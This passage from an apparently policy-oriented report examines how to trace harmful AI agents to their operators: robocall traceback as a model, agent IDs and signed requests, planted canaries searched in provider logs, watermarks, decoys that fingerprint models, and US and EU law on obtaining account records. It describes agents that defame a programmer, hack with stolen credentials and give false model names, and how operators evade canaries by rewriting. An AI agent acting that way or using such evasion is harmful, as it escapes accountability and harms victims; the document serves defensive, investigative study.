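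The FCC can cut off a carrier that ignores requests to trace calls by removing it from a database of approved carriers. Other carriers must then refuse its calls. Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, reports that the FCC removed eight companies for this reason on 13 November 2026. It has removed more than 1,400 since January 2025, though many were removed for faulty paperwork.

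The latest full-year figures in the FCC's reports to Congress are for 2024. The Industry Traceback Group (2025) compared them with the year before:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Traces of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average number of hops between carriers | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Carriers that ignored at least three requests | 94 | 77 |
| Share of completed traces that led to a warning or cut-off for the caller | 84% | 69% |
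| Subpoenas and other investigative demands to the group | 198 | 330 |

About 5,000 traces a year is small compared with the number of illegal calls, but each trace represents a campaign that may include millions of calls, so cutting off one caller can stop a great many of them.

It is harder to say how much this has reduced fraud. Bercu told Congress that complaints to the Federal Trade Commission had fallen by more than 70% from their level before a 2019 law strengthened the system. But carriers also started blocking and authenticating calls during this period, so the drop can't all be attributed to tracing. Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for ‘Intentionally’ Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*, an article on a trade blog very hostile to the FCC, reports that robocall complaints doubled between December 2024 and September 2025.

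The same article quotes Tom Walker, a former fraud investigator at AT&T and T-Mobile, who found 49 carriers that had failed to answer at least 85% of their trace requests between April 2023 and December 2024. The FCC removed 31 of them, taking two years on average, and the other 18 were still in good standing when he wrote. One carrier, which had submitted a medical article about hysterectomies as its robocall prevention plan, stayed in the database for months after it stopped responding to traces.

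Finding the caller doesn't guarantee that they will pay a penalty either. The FCC fined Steve Kramer $6 million in 2024 for robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. He didn't pay, and the FCC referred the debt to the Justice Department. The government collected no fines under the robocall statute that year.

### How well this would work for agents

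Tracing an agent's network connections is fairly similar to tracing a phone call. A website's operator can identify the hosting provider that a connection came from, the provider can identify its tenant, and if the tenant is a service that runs agents for others, it can identify its own customer. A 24-hour deadline would help a lot, because addresses are reassigned and machines are shut down.

The connection to the website comes from the operator's software, so the model provider is not a link in this chain. A piece of text has no "previous carrier" to look up. An investigator might identify the model provider from the agent's files or from the host's network records, if the host kept any. Otherwise, the investigator would have to ask each provider to search its logs, perhaps for a marker the investigator had planted.

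Asking every provider may be more feasible than it sounds. The Industry Traceback Group identified 714 carriers in its 2024 traces, 275 of them new to it, whereas a few companies run most of the leading hosted models. A shared portal could send one request to all of these companies. But carriers look up a specific call by its numbers and time, a much narrower search than checking every customer's prompts for a phrase. A portal also wouldn't help with a model that runs on the operator's own computer.

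Enforcement would be harder too. The FCC can threaten to exclude a phone carrier because the carrier needs other carriers to accept its calls. Model providers don't depend on victims' websites in this way. Websites could block an uncooperative host's addresses, but that would also block the host's innocent customers. A regulator would have to create an equivalent threat for model providers, such as making a licence or access to computing power conditional on answering tracing requests.

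Robocallers have already shown how people might evade such a system. Bercu described networks of shell companies that sign up with US carriers, send their calls, and reappear under a new name when caught. In 2025, traces turned up at least 30 new carriers a month on average (Rupy, 2026, *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*). Some carriers claim they can't find the call in their records. In about 7% of completed traces in 2024, a carrier reported that someone had hacked its customer's system or account. A company that resells access to models or rents out servers could use all of these tricks and excuses.

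The procedure also works better for repeated harms than for single ones. If an agent sends the same scam to a million people, investigators lose little if they can trace only a few of the messages. The attack on Scott Shambaugh was a single blog post, so investigators would have had nothing else to trace if that one trace had failed.

### Identifiers that the agent carries

An agent would be easier to trace if it identified itself when it acted. Websites have traditionally recognised bots from a line of text that each visitor's software sends about itself, but anyone can fake that text. A signed web request is much harder to fake. The company behind the agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key at a known web address. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign details of each request, such as its destination and time, and the website checks the signature against the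 public key. The signature soon expires, so an eavesdropper gets little use from copying it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force published the underlying standard in 2024 and has since been adapting it for bots. OpenAI started signing requests from its ChatGPT agent this way in 2025. If such an agent did something harmful, the website could tell from its own records to ask OpenAI, and could supply the signature and time to help find the session. But like Visa's signatures for shopping agents, OpenAI's signatures identify only the company.

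In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and letting the people who deal with it look up associated information. One reason they give is that investigators may not know whom to investigate after an incident. They consider IDs most worthwhile where a system can have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting people. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), suggests attaching IDs only to some outputs and making them visible only to certain parties, so an ID need not reveal the user's name to everyone. For tracing, a provider could keep the record that links an ID to a user, as a vehicle registry does for licence plates.

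An agent may also carry a delegated credential, which lets it act for a user. The usual standard for this is OAuth, which lets a calendar app, for example, read someone's email without having their password. If the agent acts as the user, the website's log may show only the user. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which recommends tokens that identify both the agent and the person who authorised it. These would help to distinguish what a person did from what their agent did. The paper concludes that existing standards work well enough for an agent inside one organisation, but much less well when agents work across organisations or delegate tasks to other agents.

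*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the same weakness as a reason for separate agent IDs. An OAuth token can't link an agent's activity on one website to its activity on another, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. A persistent ID could do both. If MJ Rathbun had carried one, it could have linked the agent's calls to several model providers, as long as they all recorded the ID.

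In a February 2026 concept paper, the cybersecurity centre at the US standards agency NIST asked how organisations should identify agents, authorise their actions and keep logs that link actions to agents. NIST also launched a wider initiative on agent standards that month. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other safety measures depend on.

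These identifiers would mostly help when the operator is cooperative but careless. Someone whose agent hacks a gym's booking system probably wants to know, and an ID would let the gym reach them in minutes. A company with thousands of agents could also use IDs to find out which one to switch off.

A hostile operator would leave the identifier out. Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so an unsigned agent can pass for a person. A website could refuse all unsigned visitors, but it would turn away nearly all of its human users until they could prove they were human. A more practical rule would require IDs for a few risky actions, such as opening an account for a bot or sending messages in bulk.

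Stolen identifiers are worse than missing ones because they point to the wrong person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials and servers, and could presumably have used other people's agent IDs if they had found any. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

Telephone carriers have some experience with both problems, because they already sign calls to vouch for the caller's number. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the carrier where the call started had signed the call in 65% of that year's traces, which made that carrier easier to find. But in about 75 traces, a call with a false number had the highest level of assurance, and about 45 traces involved such calls from hacked calling platforms. The FCC has since proposed stricter conditions for these signatures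 and tougher vetting between carriers, according to Mondaq's *FCC Targets Robocall Bad Actor Providers*.

Some scammers have moved to SIM boxes, devices that make one operation look like thousands of ordinary mobile phones. An agent that drives a normal browser through home internet connections is a close equivalent. But SIM boxes cost more than internet calling, and Bercu noted that they usually need someone in the United States, whom the police can arrest. Agent IDs might similarly force hostile operators to use more expensive methods, but an agent that pretends to be human doesn't need anyone on site.

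## Planting a marker for the model provider to find

An operator can leave the ID off an agent, but the agent still has to read things to do its work. If it runs on a hosted model, the provider logs most of what it reads under somebody's account. Chocron and colleagues propose to use this. An investigator puts something distinctive where the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks the provider whose logs contain it. They call the distinctive thing a canary. (The method can't reach a model that runs on the operator's own computer.)

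A US investigation came close to this in 2025. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes how an undercover federal agent chatted with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its answers. The government then got a warrant for the account that contained this text, and OpenAI apparently replied with a spreadsheet of data. Nobody had planted a marker, because the suspect supplied the distinctive text himself, but the search also went from a piece of text to an account.

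### How the search works

The protocol has four steps:

1. The investigator works out what the agent reads and draws up a list of signals that would look ordinary there. They pick *k* of these at random, keep the choice secret, and write them into something the agent will read. This secret set is *K*.
2. They record when the agent read it, and add a margin on either side to allow for queues and for clocks that disagree.
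3. They send *K*, the time window and a threshold *m* to each participating provider. The provider checks the input of every session active in the window and counts how many of the *k* signals it contains. A session is one conversation, or one run of an agent at a task.
4. The provider ranks the sessions that contain at least *m* signals. It can act on the list itself or return it to the investigator.

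The search runs on the provider's machines, so the investigator doesn't see unrelated customers' prompts. Unlike agent IDs, it doesn't require operators to register or identify themselves in advance.

In the Rathbun case, an investigator could have left a comment on GitHub containing an invented reference code. GitHub would have recorded the time, and a reply from the agent would have confirmed that it had read the comment. The operator was switching between several companies' models, but whichever company processed the comment should have had the code in its logs.

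This would have identified an account whose agent read the comment, but not necessarily the account behind the attack. The investigator would have had to argue that one agent did both because it used the same GitHub account throughout, and then look for the attack in the older logs, if the provider still had them.

An agent that has stopped running won't read a new canary, but Chocron and colleagues also allow an investigator to use any passage the agent has already read, if it is long enough to be unique within the window. Anything Shambaugh had written to the agent on GitHub might have worked.

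### Getting the agent to read it

An investigator can place canaries directly when the agent accepts messages, as a scam chatbot or an automated phone line does. The investigator starts or continues a conversation and includes the canaries in their own messages. The time window can be short because the investigator knows to the second when they sent each message.

Indirect placement is for agents that choose their own targets. The investigator has to guess where the agent will go next and plant canaries there. This is easy if the agent keeps harassing the same person, and fairly easy if it is working through a company's staff directory. It is much harder if the investigator knows only that the agent tends to attack small hospitals. The investigator also needs a way to learn when the agent reads a canary, such as a file that reports when it is opened. If the guess is wrong, the agent never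 reads the canary and the search finds nothing, but the mistake doesn't incriminate anyone else.

Canaries are harder to use on public web pages. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, set up 20 websites that gave each visiting scraper (a program that collects web pages) its own set of made-up facts, such as a person's home town. They then asked 18 commercial chatbots about the sites and used the facts in the answers to work out which scrapers supplied which chatbots. The planted text did reach commercial models, but chatbots sometimes answered from stored copies of the pages, including copies made by search engines. A canary on a public page could therefore reach a model well outside the time window, or appear in the session of somebody who had only asked a chatbot a question. Giving every visitor a different canary, as Seiden and colleagues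 did, would at least distinguish the agent's own visit from a search engine's.

### Exact strings and matters of style

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as a reference code, a filename or a long random number. The provider finds it with a plain text search. In tests by Chocron and colleagues, this search recovered every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the pages the hacking agent read, when nothing had filtered the agent's input.

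Ordinary software can lose such a string even when no one is trying to hide. A phone agent may transcribe a code incorrectly, a web agent may summarise a page before passing it on, and an agent with a long history may replace old messages with a shorter paraphrase. When the researchers used a language model to extract the content of web pages, the eight best canaries got through more than 60% of the time. Codes in filenames or visible text generally survived better than codes in hidden parts of a page.

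A semantic canary is a property of meaning or style, so it can remain after the text is reworded. For conversations, the researchers listed 30 habits, such as carrying one analogy through a whole explanation, using Latin phrases, or conceding a point and then taking it back. For web pages, they listed 28 types of page and feature, such as hobby sites and charity campaigns. The investigator uses a language model to add the chosen properties to the text. To find them, the provider needs a trained classifier that analyzes either the session's text or the activations, which are the numbers the hosted model computed while processing that text.

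None of these properties identifies anyone by itself. Many people ask rhetorical questions, but fewer also quote Latin and give every time to the minute. The researchers dropped candidates that were very rare or very common in a sample of 500 ordinary texts, and favoured properties that carried information the agent needed. The scheme's security depends on keeping the chosen properties secret, not the full list, which an operator might obtain. There are 142,506 ways to choose five properties from the list of 30.

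### Why a mark on the output usually isn't enough

To watermark text, a provider slightly biases the model's choice of words so that anyone with the right key can later detect the bias. The usual kind of watermark shows only that a particular model wrote the text, because every customer of that model produces the same mark. Canaries avoid this problem because they go into the agent's input, where the provider's log already links them to an account.

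A provider can design a watermark to carry an account number. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives the example of a romance scammer who runs a bot on ChatGPT and moves to another messaging platform whenever one bans it. The paper describes a scheme that would trace the bot's messages to the scammer's account. Numbering 180 million users takes 28 binary digits. The provider would hold 56 secret keys, two for each digit, and mark each customer's text with the 28 keys that match their number.

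This would work on text that the agent had already published, so nobody would need to lure it into reading anything. Tracing a user takes a longer passage than detecting machine writing, and the attack on Shambaugh, at 1,100 words, would have been a good candidate. But the provider has to mark every customer's output in advance, and a large enough rewrite still removes the mark. Cohen and colleagues prove that their scheme tolerates some editing, but they also cite proofs that a determined and well-resourced adversary can defeat strong watermarks.

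Some other marks work only if the operator adds them. In *Is This Your Agent?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train an agent to explain its actions in two slightly different styles, and the order of the styles encodes an identity in binary. Their decoder read 98.5% of the digits correctly. A company could use this to prove that an agent was or wasn't its own, but someone running a scam would have no reason to add the mark.

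Victims can also try to work out which model is attacking them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that withhold fake credentials until the agent names its model and writes something, such as a plan for a software change. On two of these decoys, combining the declared name with the writing style identified the right model out of 15 in at least 90% of runs. Agents told to give a false name usually did, and the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%, while writing style alone was still right 77% of the time. An investigator could use the result to decide which provider to ask first, but it wouldn't identify the account, and many companies may host the same open model.

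### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries in three settings. For conversations, a language model wrote 200,000 chats of twelve turns each, and about 180,000 served as the unmarked comparison. For web pages, the researchers took 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, to plant canaries in, and compared the results with about 200,000 unmarked pages. For security, an agent using a small model attempted 15 purpose-built hacking puzzles with canaries in their web pages. The researchers also recorded 300 attempts without canaries, half to set the detector's thresholds and half to measure false matches.

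The table shows the results with five canaries per session. "General rewriting" means the operator's software rephrased everything before the model read it. "Targeted rewriting" means the software also had the full list of properties and tried to replace any it found. The false matches come from unmarked sessions that nobody had rewritten.

| Setting | Canaries needed for a match | Found, no resistance | Found, general rewriting | Found, targeted rewriting | False matches |
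|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Security puzzles | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Canaries in web pages were the hardest to remove because a page repeats its purpose in its menus, headings and text, while a chat message may show a habit only once. But web pages also had by far the most false matches. Requiring all five canaries would have cut these to 2.0%, but would have found only 86.3% of the marked pages.

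Planting more canaries helps because the search can still succeed if a few are lost. *Who Owns This Agent?* found this for conversations and security puzzles. *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks* found the same in a much smaller experiment, with 200 synthetic chats and a detector that only looks for keywords. When a match required two canaries, planting three instead of two raised recovery after paraphrasing from 47.5% to 78.5%. Requiring all three lowered it to 32%.

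#### What resistance cost the operator

In a conversation test with nine canaries, targeted rewriting more than doubled the length of the messages and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. A scam agent that lost that many of the figures its victims sent would presumably make less money. An operator determined to avoid every possible match would have fared even worse, having to discard 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of web pages or 43% of security sessions in the strictest tests.

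The effect of targeted rewriting on the agent's performance is less clear in the security setting. The rewriting cut the share of puzzles the agent solved from 39% to 17% with six canaries, and from 31% to 9% with seven. With five canaries, the number used in the table, the agent solved slightly more puzzles with the rewriting (25.0%) than without it (21.4%). This difference is probably noise, because each figure comes from only 28 attempts, so there is no good estimate of how much performance an operator would lose by reducing recovery to 71.4%.

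#### How far to trust the numbers

The 96.4% recovery rate for security is 27 of 28 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. The false-match rate for that setting comes from 150 unmarked attempts at the same 15 puzzles. The researchers disclose that they chose the security detector's sensitivity after seeing how each option performed.

A more serious problem is that the marked web pages and security sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and the researchers ran no comparison with matched lengths. A detector that looks for 28 properties will find more of them in longer text even if nobody planted them, so length may explain part of the gap between recovery and false matches. The conversations don't have this problem, but a language model wrote all of them. Real customers paste in contracts, homework and code, and nobody has measured how often these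 would match by accident.

No commercial provider took part in the tests. The largest test of search speed covered 13,000 documents. The time needed to search for exact strings grew in proportion to the number of documents, which is encouraging, but the test was far from the conditions of a live service. A real search would also work only if the provider had kept the prompts.

### A hundred innocent sessions

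Even a small false-match rate can produce a long list of innocent people, because nearly everyone in the time window is innocent. Chocron and colleagues found 79% of marked conversations and falsely matched 0.20% of unmarked ones in their strictest conversation test, which planted nine canaries and required six for a match.

Suppose 50,000 sessions were active at a provider during the window, and one of them belonged to the agent. The search would return about 100 innocent sessions (50,000 × 0.002), and 79% of the time it would also return the agent's session. Even then, a session chosen at random from the list would have less than a 1% chance of being the agent's.

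The more lenient setting in the table, which requires three of five canaries, would produce about 750 innocent matches. The keyword experiment found no false matches in 200 unmarked chats, but that sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 1.5%, which would also produce 750.

The investigator can repeat the test. They draw a new secret set, place it in a later conversation with the same agent, and ask which accounts match both times. Suppose the same 50,000 accounts are active again, with one session each, and the errors in the two searches are independent:

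- The expected number of innocent accounts that match twice is 50,000 × 0.002² = 0.2.
- The probability that the agent's account matches twice is 0.79² ≈ 62%.

An account that matched both times would then have about a 76% chance of being the agent's. With a third draw, the investigator could accept any account that matched in at least two of the three. This would find the agent's account 89% of the time and wrongly accept about 0.6 innocent accounts on average.

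The errors probably aren't independent. People and businesses send similar text from one day to the next, so a law firm whose letters matched on Monday because of their Latin and careful qualifications could easily match again on Thursday. Busy accounts also have more chances to match by accident. At a false-match rate of 0.20% per session, an account with 500 sessions in the window has a 63% chance of at least one match, and would match in two separate searches about 40% of the time. Misses can repeat too. If the agent's software shortens every message before passing it on, it may remove both sets of canaries.

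A shorter window would help more reliably, because cutting it to a tenth would leave about 10 innocent matches instead of 100. The provider could also compare the agent's replies with the model's output in each of the matching sessions. If the investigator received a 200-word message and one session contains the same 200 words, the other 99 hardly matter. (The agent's software can change the message before sending it, so the lack of such a match wouldn't clear anyone.)

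Exact strings mostly avoid false matches. A random identifier of the usual length won't appear in 50,000 unrelated sessions by chance, so one search is enough. If the operator is careless or doesn't know that the agent is causing harm, an investigator has little reason to use another kind of marker.

### Who may ask, and what a match justifies

Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised parties, log them for audit, and have the provider's abuse team or a legal process review the matches before anyone acts. They don't say who would authorise these parties, which matters because if anyone could request a search, a company could plant canaries on pages that its critics' agents were likely to read, and an abusive former partner could send one to somebody's email assistant. Either could then ask for the name of the person running the agent. Keeping the name private and having the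 provider deal with the account would be safer, at least when the victim mainly wants the agent to stop.

OpenAI's rule that government requests must identify the account unambiguously does not suit these searches well. Pfefferkorn asks how OpenAI would apply the rule if the text in a warrant matched several accounts. She considered the 2025 warrant properly narrow because it sought only the account with one specific prompt and two long, specific responses, which made a false match very unlikely. A request for a unique reference code would be about as narrow, but one for anyone who showed six of nine habits of speech would be far broader. Whether a court could lawfully order that broader search is a separate question.

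An auditor would need to know that the investigator chose the set *K* before the search. Otherwise, someone who already had a suspect could pick nine habits from the suspect's writing and present the match as a discovery. The investigator could prevent this by filing *K* with a court or the provider before planting it. The provider would have to record how many sessions it searched, how many matched, and who received the names.

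The provider's own use of markers also needs auditing. *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an entry in an OECD incident database, records an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent contained hidden code that detected users in China or behind Chinese proxies and encoded this in their prompts without telling them. Whether or not the allegation is true, a marker that helps an investigator find one scammer could also let a provider sort its customers without their having any way to know.

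What the provider can justify doing about a match depends mostly on how many innocent accounts are likely to be on the same list. If there are a hundred, the provider can reasonably preserve the matching records while staff search the logs for the agent's replies. Suspending every account on the list would cut off about a hundred innocent customers to stop one agent, and even a warning would falsely accuse many people.

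A unique code in a single account is much stronger evidence. It would give the police a specific account to name in a request. If the harm is continuing, it could also justify suspending the API key at once and telling the account holder why. But it shows only that somebody's software sent the planted text to the model through that account, perhaps with a stolen key. Even if the key was stolen, suspending it is still right, because this stops the agent and alerts the owner to the theft.

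## How governments obtain records about an account

A planted code may lead police to one account, but they still need the provider to tell them whose account it is. In the United States, the main law on government demands for account records is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It has three tiers, and the government has to show more to get more sensitive records.

The bottom rung is a subpoena, a written demand that an agency or prosecutor can usually issue without a judge's approval. Under the central provision, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a subpoena is enough to get a customer's:

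- name
- address
- telephone connection records, or session times and durations
- length of service, start date and types of service used
- telephone number or other subscriber number or identity, including any temporarily assigned network address
- means and source of payment, including any credit card or bank account number

Congress added the session times, network addresses and payment details in 2001. Before that, the list was mainly useful for telephone accounts.

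These items are often enough to find an operator's name. In the furniture fraud, subpoenas alone could take investigators from the marketplace and the cloud host to the operator's internet company and bank. (Banks are outside the Act, but a grand jury can subpoena their records too.)

The middle level of legal process is a court order. The government must give a judge "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. This standard is lower than the probable cause needed for a warrant. The order covers other non-content records, which for an agent would probably include the time and size of each API call and the cloud host's logs of network connections.

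The results of a model provider's safety classifiers are harder to classify as content or non-content. The provider creates them, but a label such as "phishing" reveals something about what the customer wrote. The Act defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, so a cautious investigator would get a warrant for the labels as well.

With a warrant, the highest level of legal process, the government can obtain content such as prompts, responses and the files on a rented server. The Act requires a warrant in every case only for certain communications stored for 180 days or less. For other content, the government can use a subpoena or a court order if it notifies the customer, though it can delay the notice. However, large providers have insisted on a warrant for all content since a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution protects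 stored email.

An agency investigating telemarketing fraud can also get the name, address and place of business of a provider's customer who is engaged in telemarketing with just a formal written request. This might apply to someone whose agent phones people to sell them fake investments.

### Preservation, secrecy and emergencies

A provider may delete records before legal process arrives. A government agency can therefore send a preservation request, which obliges the provider to keep its existing records for 90 days. The agency can renew the request for another 90 days. It doesn't need a judge's approval to make the request, but it can't see the records until it obtains a subpoena, court order or warrant.

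A preservation request can't recover deleted logs or require the provider to record the agent's future activity. Police also have to identify an account in the request, so they can't use one to preserve records at a model provider they haven't yet linked to the agent.

The government doesn't have to tell customers when it obtains their subscriber records, or when it uses a warrant to obtain their content. The companies often tell them anyway. OpenAI notifies the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids the notice or there are exceptional circumstances, such as a compromised account. It may also notify a user about a preservation request.

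An operator who is notified of a request for their records could delete a rented server within minutes. To prevent this, the government can ask a court to forbid the provider from telling the customer, for example because the customer might destroy evidence or flee. Without notice, however, an innocent account holder whose API key was stolen may not know there is a request to object to.

In an emergency, a provider may choose to disclose records without legal process if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI asks the requesting agency to explain why it has no time to get legal process and how the data would prevent the harm. An agent disabling a hospital's computers might create such an emergency, but one defaming a programmer would not.

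### Whether the Act covers model providers

The Act applies to two types of company. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive messages, as an email company does. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing. A cloud host easily fits the second definition, but it is less certain that a model provider does.

Pfefferkorn's March 2026 lecture, *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, provides part of the case for covering exchanges with hosted AI models. She points out that courts have treated the data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries and text typed into online forms as content. A prompt is very similar, and she argues that the model's response is content too,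 because it conveys the substance of the exchange.

Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, reach the same conclusion from the Act's history. They argue that an electronic communication doesn't need to involve a second person, since Congress meant to protect people who upload data for their own storage or processing. This reading would suit agents, because much of their traffic consists of one program sending text to another. But they also want Congress to rewrite the Act with a single warrant rule for content and a modern definition of processing services, so they evidently consider the current wording inadequate.

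The government seems to agree that the Act applies. It cited the Act when it applied for the 2025 warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the government agent may have copied the wording from his usual template.

The text of the Stored Communications Act gives reason to doubt that it covers companies that run AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* notes that the Act doesn't apply to records held by a party to the communication. An email company carries messages between other people, whereas someone who prompts a model is arguably writing to the company that runs it. The website cases support the view that a prompt is an electronic communication, but they don't fully answer this objection, because the company receiving the prompt must also be a covered provider. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that JetBlue, an airline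 that took bookings through its website, was not one.

Treating a model provider as a remote computing service avoids some of this difficulty, because API customers pay the provider to process their data. But the Act's rules on content held by such a service apply only if the provider holds the content solely to store or process it, and isn't authorised to access it to provide other services. Model providers check prompts for misuse, and some train models on customers' chats.

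In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosure did not apply to Snap and Meta because they could access and use their customers' content for their own business. The case began when a murder defendant demanded material from their platforms. Pell and Salgado strongly criticised the ruling in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (2024). In *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications*, Yamada describes a brief that urged the California Supreme Court to reject the ruling.

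This reasoning is a bigger problem for consumer chatbots than for APIs. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on API data by default, but it keeps abuse monitoring logs. A court would have to decide whether looking for misuse is part of the processing service or a separate use of the customer's content.

Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of privacy lawyers thought the Act probably covers many chatbots, but accepted that a court could disagree because the Act's definitions are outdated. That view seems about right for APIs too. The practical arguments for coverage are good, but they depend on definitions written in the 1980s without language models in mind.

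#### If the Act did not apply

For an agent that calls a model through an API, losing the Act's protection would have little effect on access to the account holder's name, which police can get with a subpoena either way. It would matter much more for the prompts, which a prosecutor could then demand with an ordinary grand jury subpoena unless the Constitution required a warrant. The provider could also give the prompts to the police voluntarily, which the Act forbids covered companies to do except in limited circumstances.

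Police would lose some powers too. The provider would have no duty under the Act to honour a preservation request, and the Act's secrecy orders would not bind it. If the operator's software also saved its prompts on a rented server, the Act would protect that copy at the cloud host but not the identical copy in the model provider's logs.

### What companies require and how often governments ask

For now, company policy partly determines which legal process a government needs. OpenAI's US company discloses content to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, but accepts a subpoena for other data. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud hosts, has the same rule. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", a policy Pfefferkorn finds more ambiguous. The FBI nevertheless used a warrant to get a suspect's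 Grok prompts.

Anthropic says US authorities may, for example, use a search warrant to request content, and a subpoena or certain court orders to request other data. It also encourages agencies to ask the customer directly where possible. This is reasonable if the customer is a company whose employee misused an agent, but it doesn't help police trying to find out who the customer is.

The number of requests is small but growing fast. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The total, 794, is about 11 times the number 18 months earlier. The table shows earlier periods for which the companies also reported how many requests led to disclosure.

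| Company and period | Non-content requests | Led to disclosure | Content requests | Led to disclosure | Emergency requests | Led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 43 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 146 | 75 | 62 | 10 | 1 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. It received no requests for data in the first half of that year.

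In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests but only 65% of non-content requests. Judges have usually already reviewed content requests, which may be why more of them succeed. The figures exclude national security requests, which US companies are allowed to report only in broad ranges. They also don't separate chatbot users from API customers, so they don't show how often police were looking for the operator of an agent.

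### Records in another country

The Act mainly hinders foreign police because it generally prevents covered US companies from giving them content directly, but it lets those companies volunteer other records. *Cross-border access to electronic evidence in criminal matters* (Sachoulidou, 2024) describes how this kind of informal cooperation with providers developed alongside the official channels. OpenAI's US company sometimes answers foreign demands directly, if they would bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure is consistent with US law.

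The traditional official channel is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence. Police in Belgium, for example, would send a request through their authorities to the US Justice Department, which would review it and have a prosecutor apply to a US judge for a warrant. The evidence would then return through the same offices. When the European Commission proposed a faster system in 2018, it said such requests took ten months on average.

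The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires covered providers to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. It also allows the US to make agreements that let a partner country's authorities send orders for content directly to US companies. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, and the European Union opened negotiations for one in 2019.

An order under one of these agreements must concern a serious crime and identify a specific person, account or similar target. It also can't target an American or anyone in the United States. This restriction is hard to apply when the operator is anonymous, because police may need the records to tell whether the operator is American.

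US demands can conflict with foreign law too. A provider has 14 days to ask a court to change or cancel a demand for content if it concerns someone who is neither an American nor a US resident and complying might break a partner country's law. The court weighs both countries' interests and the importance of the evidence.

#### The EU e-Evidence Regulation

According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1543* (2023), the EU's faster system has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one EU country send a production order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider's headquarters and servers can be anywhere, as long as it offers services in the EU. EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings* gives the main deadlines:

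- 10 days to produce data
- 8 hours in an emergency
- 60 days to keep data under a preservation order, with a possible extension of 30 days

Countries must be able to fine a provider up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to comply.

The Regulation has a separate category for data that authorities request solely to identify a user. It covers IP addresses and, where necessary, the port numbers and exact times needed to distinguish customers who share an address. According to the Regulation's preamble, addresses requested for any other purpose count as traffic data, which is harder to get (European Union, 2023).

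A prosecutor can approve an order for subscriber or identification data for any crime. Orders for content and other traffic data need a judge's approval and are available only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years and for certain listed offences, including attacks on computer systems. Defamation is a crime in some European countries, so police there could in principle use an identification order to find the operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun.

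The Regulation clearly covers email services, cloud hosts and platforms where users can talk to each other. It excludes financial services, so police have to use other procedures for payment records.

AI services are harder to classify. A service that doesn't let users communicate with each other qualifies only if it stores or processes data for them and storage is a defining part of what it offers. The preamble excludes services where users communicate only with the provider, such as online legal or accounting advice. A chatbot that keeps years of conversations and uploaded files could meet the storage requirement, and one with group chats might qualify without meeting it.

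A plain API for calling a model probably fails both tests. Its customers don't use it to talk to each other, and they pay for the model's answer, not for the log the provider keeps to detect abuse. The preamble's definition of processing fits a language model very well, but processing isn't enough without storage. Investigators may therefore be able to use the Regulation to get a person's chatbot history but not the prompts of an agent the same person runs.

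### A Belgian investigation

Suppose an agent breaks into a Belgian clinic's booking system. The network address in the clinic's log belongs to a cloud host in Singapore. The agent uses a model from a US company that serves its API customers from the United States, but the police don't know this yet.

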